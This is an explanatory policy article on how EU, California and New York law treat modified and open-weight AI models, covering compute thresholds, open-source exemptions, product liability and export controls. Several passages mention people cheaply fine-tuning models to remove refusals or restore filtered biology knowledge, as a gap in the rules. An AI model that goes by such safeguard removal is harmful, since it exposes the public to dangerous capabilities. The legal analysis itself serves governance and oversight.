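The EU AI Act places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) generally count a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (FLOP, or single arithmetic steps) and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Providers must document the model, inform companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk. The provider of such a model must also evaluate it, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft.

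A company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The European Commission treats a modification as an indicator of such a change if it uses more than one-third as much computing as went into the original. *General-purpose AI models*, a guide by the law firm CMS, treats the significant change as the test and the one-third figure as a rule of thumb. In its *General FAQ*, the Commission repeats the figure and expects modifiers to become providers only in "exceptional circumstances".

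The guidelines don't bind companies or the EU's Court of Justice, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. It also plans to review them as technology changes, so it could move the threshold without amending the Act.

The one-third criterion applies only to outsiders. According to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), if the original provider trains its model further, or somebody does so on its behalf, the result still counts as the same model, however much computing they use. This helps address a loophole that Williams and colleagues had described, in which a developer sets up a subsidiary to do fine-tuning that the law bars the developer from doing.

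### One fine-tune in numbers

Suppose a developer trained a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. A standard estimate of training compute is 6 × parameters × tokens:

6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP

The threshold for a modifier is a third of the original model's training compute, or 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP in this case. A hospital group that fine-tunes the whole model on 1 billion tokens of clinical notes uses 4.2 × 10^20 FLOP, one five-thousandth of the threshold.

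| Tokens of further training | Compute (FLOP) | Share of original | Provider under the criterion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 4.2 × 10^20 | 0.007% | No |
| 500 billion | 2.1 × 10^23 | 3.3% | No |
| 6 trillion | 2.5 × 10^24 | 40% | Yes |

If the modifier doesn't know the original compute and can't estimate it, a substitute threshold applies. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27* gives it as a third of 10^25 FLOP for models with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP for others. For the model in the example, the substitute is about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP, which the modifier would reach after 79 billion tokens instead of 5 trillion, so the company in the second row would be a provider. A developer that doesn't disclose its training compute can therefore create legal obligations for the companies that modify its model.

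artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* lists the substitute figures without explaining that they are substitutes. A company relying on that page could wrongly conclude that it had become a provider.

Cursor may be one of the exceptional cases. Cursor's Lee Robinson said that Kimi K2.5 accounted for only about a quarter of the computing behind Composer 2. That would mean Cursor used about three times as much computing as Moonshot, or nine times the threshold. If Robinson counted computing as the Commission does, Cursor became the provider of a modified model by offering Composer 2 in the EU.

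A modifier that becomes a provider normally has to document only its own changes and the data it added. But if the original model poses systemic risk, the modifier takes on all the systemic-risk duties. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* notes that both the modifier and the original provider may have to comply.

### What the compute criterion misses

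The amount of compute used to modify a model is a poor measure of how dangerous the modification is. Williams and colleagues cite research by Davidson and colleagues, who found that fine-tuning typically took less than 1% of the compute used in the original training. Most of the enhancements in that research improved test scores by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have. Someone could therefore greatly improve a model's abilities in a dangerous field and stay far below the threshold of one-third of the original training compute.

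Removing safeguards can take even less compute. O'Brien and colleagues' largest attempt to restore filtered biology knowledge would have needed more than 500 times as much text to reach the one-third threshold. The Commission could still find a significant change in systemic risk, because the threshold is only an indicator. But it would first have to notice the fork, and people who remove a model's refusals have little reason to notify it.

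The high threshold does protect ordinary users. The Commission couldn't usefully supervise the maker of every model on Hugging Face. The hospital group in the example would gain little safety from documenting a model whose training it never saw.

### The AI Act's exemption for open-source models

A provider that releases a model under a free and open-source licence doesn't have to prepare the technical documentation for regulators or for companies that build on the model. It still needs a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data.

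The licence must let people use, modify and distribute the model without commercial restrictions, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. Charging for commercial use disqualifies the provider. MIT and Apache 2.0 meet the licence condition, but the Kimi K3 licence probably doesn't, because it has a special rule for hosts.

Collecting personal data in return for access also counts as monetisation, unless the provider uses the data only for security and makes no commercial gain. A developer that asks for contact details before a download to record who accepted its terms should therefore not share those details with its sales department.

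The EU AI Act's exemption for open-source models doesn't cover models with systemic risk. Their providers must assess and reduce the risks even if they give the weights away, and must do most of that work before publication because they can't recall the weights afterwards. For the most capable models, the Act therefore largely reflects the argument that an irreversible release calls for more care beforehand.

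A developer can also shift responsibility by excluding the EU market. If another company builds a model into a product sold in the EU, the original developer normally keeps the duties for the model. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reports an exception for developers that have explicitly excluded distribution there. Excluding the EU in a licence can therefore change which company answers to the Commission, even though it can't stop copies of the model from reaching the EU.

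### Manufacturer's control in EU product liability

The European Union's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024) covers compensation for damage caused by defective products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853* gives the same date as the deadline for putting the directive into national law. An injured person must show that a product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. The AI Act doesn't give injured people compensation, and the Commission's guidelines don't apply to liability law.

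The European Union counts software as a product whether people download it or use it over a network, and treats providers of AI systems as manufacturers. It does not count information or "the mere source code of software" as a product. A court might have to decide whether a file of weights on its own is software or information. Weights built into an app are much more clearly a component of a product.

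Under the Directive, a manufacturer has "manufacturer's control" over a change to its product if it makes the change itself, or authorises or consents to somebody else making it. It also has control if it can supply software updates, directly or through another company.

A manufacturer can normally avoid liability by showing that the defect probably didn't exist when the product went on the market. It can't use this defence for a defect that comes from software, a missing safety update or a substantial modification within its control. A company that hosts its own AI product therefore remains exposed to liability as long as it can update the product. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and then supplies it to others becomes liable as a manufacturer, except for defects in parts the modification didn't affect.

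This definition is hard to apply to open licences. Apache 2.0 gives everyone permission to modify the model, so a claimant could argue that the developer authorised every fork and legally controls them all. The developer could reply that a general permission isn't consent to a particular change it never saw. The Directive's recitals, which explain its aims, support the developer to some extent, because they say that making it technically possible to add a component isn't consent on its own. If the claimant's argument succeeded, a developer could legally control forks that it can't find or change.

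### Open-source software and product liability

That argument will not arise for many developers of free models, because the Directive excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. IAPP's *EU Product Liability Directive 101 chart* (2024) adds that supplying software in exchange for personal data can count as commercial.

Suppose a volunteer fine-tunes a model on medical texts and gives it away, and a company builds it into a paid symptom checker. A man with chest pain follows the app's advice to go back to bed and suffers lasting heart damage. Under the Directive, he could sue the company but not the volunteer. If the company had bought the model from a commercial developer, he could probably sue both. According to a European Parliament summary, the maker of a defective component is also liable if the component caused the product's defect and the product's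 manufacturer controlled its integration.

It's less clear whether a company such as OpenAI acts commercially when it gives away model weights. It charges nothing for them, but it may improve its reputation and gain customers for its paid services. Moonshot has a weaker argument that its release of K3 is non-commercial, because it wants a share of hosts' revenue from the model.

The exemption doesn't affect claims under national law for breach of contract or negligence, so the man could still sue the volunteer for carelessness if that law allowed it. The Directive compensates only individuals, so a company that lost money because criminals used a fork to break into its network would have to rely on other law.

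### What SB 53 and the RAISE Act require

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act impose duties on developers of the largest models and hardly any on people who modify them. SB 53 sets a threshold of 10^26 operations for frontier developers, counting only the computing that a company itself has used or intends to use, including any further training of an earlier model. A company that uses 10^22 operations to fine-tune another developer's frontier model therefore doesn't qualify as a frontier developer.

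Before deploying a new frontier model, the original developer must publish a report that includes the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. If the developer is also large, it must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. The framework must explain how the developer protects unreleased weights from theft and tampering. The law doesn't forbid the developer from releasing those weights, or require it to monitor or recall forks afterwards.

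A developer may have to report a disaster involving a fork. California's SB 53 requires it to report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, and New York requires a report within 72 hours. These incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk, which SB 53 defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. A fork used to defraud a few pensioners would fall far below that threshold. California enforces SB 53 through fines, so the pensioners couldn't use it to sue the developer.

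California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have required the original developer to take reasonable care that derivatives of its model didn't cause critical harm. A modifier would have taken over this responsibility only if it spent more than $10 million on fine-tuning and used at least 3 × 10^25 operations. That compute threshold was 30% of the bill's 10^26 threshold for original models, close to the Commission's one-third. If a modifier missed either threshold, SB 1047 would have left the original developer responsible for the fork, whereas the AI Act generally gives nobody provider duties for a modification below the Commission's threshold.

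The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025, which was later amended, would have made a developer responsible for harm inflicted by someone else only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor, the other person's conduct was a foreseeable and probable result, and the developer could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm. Losing control of the weights would not have been a sufficient defense by itself, because the developer might have prevented the harm by designing or releasing the model differently.

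Ordinary negligence law raises similar questions but has no such detailed test for AI. Williams and colleagues point out that victims know much less than developers about how a model works, which makes carelessness and causation hard to prove. A developer and a modifier can agree by contract who will bear the cost of a claim, but a developer has no such agreement with a stranger who downloaded the weights.

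### Regulating the people who modify models

Williams and colleagues compare three approaches: regulating modifiers, requiring original developers to guard against harmful modifications, and relying on negligence law or voluntary guidance. They focus on the EU and the UK and use "downstream developer" for anyone who modifies another company's model, including by adding software around it.

Regulating those who modify models would let an authority act directly against a dangerous fork. It would also bring thousands of small companies under supervision, and some would ignore the rules or leave the market. Duties on original developers are easier to enforce because these developers are fewer and have more money. However, many of these duties, such as checking fine-tuning data for material on chemical weapons, would be impractical for open models.

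They recommend starting with voluntary guidance and duties on original developers, while watching for harm from modified models. If these measures prove inadequate, a modifier would come under regulation when the original model is already regulated and either of these is true:

- The modifier knowingly made a significant change to the safeguards.
- The modifier has another reason to believe that the risk may have become unacceptable, such as a warning from the original developer.

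The modifier would then have to register with an authority and show that the change didn't raise the risk to an unacceptable level, or that other measures had reduced it.

This test is better than the one-third criterion because it would cover the removal of refusals, however little computing that took. It probably wouldn't cover the clinic that unintentionally weakened a model's refusals by training it on patient notes. Williams and colleagues also suggest exempting modifiers if the original developer has shown that the model can't pose an unacceptable risk even without safeguards. OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss is the kind of evidence that might support such an exemption.

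The proposal relies on modifiers to judge their own risk and come forward. A legitimate cybersecurity company might do that, but a criminal wouldn't. If the authority caught the criminal, it would at least have a clear offence to charge. Writing in March 2025, Williams and colleagues found surprisingly few verified cases of harm from modified models, perhaps because it is hard to prove that a modification caused the harm. That difficulty would also make it hard to tell when voluntary guidance had failed.

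### When rules for modifiers reduce safety

In a 2026 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari modeled weak safety rules. They showed how a rule that covers only the company adapting a model can backfire, and what can happen when a regulator sets a minimum level of safety for both that company and the original developer.

In one example, each unit of safety brings in one unit of revenue, and each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds. The table assumes that the companies split the revenue equally.

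| Rule | Safety after developer | Final safety | Developer's profit | Adapter's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Adapter must reach 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.005 |
| Adapter must reach 1.0 | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0.41 | 0 |
| Developer must reach 0.5 and adapter 1.0 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The 0.49 rule lowers total safety by 0.01, even though it is set only just below the level that the companies reach without it. The adapter adds 0.24 more safety than it would without the rule, but the developer adds 0.25 less.

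Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak rule for adapters has this effect whenever both companies get a share of the revenue, at least when the model covers only safety and costs are like these. A rule that requires at least the unregulated level of safety can't backfire in this way. In the example, requiring the adapter to reach 1.0 doubles safety but leaves the adapter with no profit. Rules for both companies also raise safety to 1.0, and both earn more than they would without regulation because each can rely on the other to do its part.

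These results come from a theoretical model, which assumes that safety raises revenue and that both companies care only about profit, know each other's costs, obey the rules and can measure safety as a single number. Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, a first-person article about the research, acknowledges that the model doesn't measure the effect of any existing law. The AI Act regulates the companies that make general-purpose models as well as those that adapt them, so it isn't an example of a rule for adapters alone.

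The economic model fits a licensed or hosted product much better than a fork. Its proof requires the developer to receive a share of the adapter's revenue, and a developer usually receives nothing from a stranger who downloads its weights. When the developer expects no such revenue, a rule for fork makers can't reduce its investment in the way the model describes. A developer might still do less testing if it expected the law to blame only modifiers, but that would be a different argument.

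### Where governments can still act

A government can fine or prosecute people who have no contract with the developer, and can inspect their premises. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, accepts that developers lose control when they publish weights. He argues that export controls can still work, "but only at the right chokepoints".

The most obvious way for a government to control a model is to act on the developer before publication. The June 2026 directive on Fable 5 worked because Anthropic still held the weights. On ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod*, the former White House official Chris McGuire said that the Commerce Department had issued the directive as a private letter, and that the Trump administration wasn't enforcing Biden-era export controls on models. American export rules generally don't cover published software and information,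 so a similar order would apply to much less after a release. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* notes that people can host a downloadable model anywhere in the world.

China could also restrict models before they are published. Trivium China's *Kimi K3 Was So Good It Freaked Out Two Governments* discusses reports that the commerce ministry had talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI about tighter export controls, possibly including limits on sending model weights abroad. Thorbecke's *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* interprets a proposal for new controls as a signal that Beijing could stop the flow of open models, not a decision to do so. If Beijing did stop it, Western companies could keep the versions they had but might not get the next ones.

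After a model is published, a government could forbid hosts and cloud companies to offer it or require them to screen requests. It could also ask model libraries to take the files down. These measures would work best for a model as large as Kimi K3, which most users can't run on their own hardware, and less well for a smaller one such as GLM-5.3. Customers could also avoid the rules by renting servers in a country that doesn't have them.

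Deployers are often easier to find than the people who made their models. A health regulator can require a clinic to test any model it uses on patients, whether the model came from OpenAI or from an anonymous page on Hugging Face. The clinic has a reason to comply because it has a known address and could lose its permission to treat patients. A government has to rely on criminal law for people who have no known address or permission to lose. Williams and colleagues cite a British bill that would create an offence covering AI models optimised to produce child sexual abuse material. The police could use such an offence against someone who had a fork optimised for that purpose, without the developer's help.

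### Objections to restricting published weights

In the United States, a rule that developers need permission to publish weights could violate the First Amendment's protection of speech. In the 1990s, programmers challenged export licensing for encryption software, and in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) a federal appeals court held that source code is protected speech. Weights are harder to classify because people can't read them as they can read code. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections either way. These might include clear criteria, a deadline for the decision and quick access to a judge. The letter to Anthropic would compare poorly with that standard because the government never published it.

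Developers may find it awkward to claim both copyright and free speech protection for model weights. If no human wrote the weights, the copyright claim is weak, and a government could argue that the weights don't express anybody's ideas either. But sharing information can count as speech even if the information isn't a work of authorship. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the US Supreme Court treated the sharing of pharmacy records as speech.

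Another objection is that restrictions wouldn't work. In *Where the Weight Lies*, Meyers (2026) asks whether a government could implement a ban on open-weight models, and what a ban would mean for digital sovereignty, a country's ability to run its own technology without depending on other countries. A ban in one country wouldn't stop developers elsewhere from publishing models or remove existing copies. It could still keep a new and more dangerous American model off the internet, so this objection is stronger against banning old models than against delaying new ones.

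The worry about sovereignty became more concrete after the suspension of Fable 5. According to National Law Review, President Emmanuel Macron warned American leaders at the June G7 summit that their ability to switch off models overnight would hurt both the economies that relied on them and the companies that sold them. A French hospital with downloaded weights doesn't face that risk. If governments restricted new open releases, the hospital would have to choose between an ageing model it controlled and a newer one that a foreign government could withdraw.

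These objections are much weaker against a rule requiring the hospital to test its model before using it on patients, because such a rule does not restrict publication or who may have the weights. It also does nothing to stop a criminal who has a copy. The only reliable way to keep a model from criminals is to stop its developer from publishing it.
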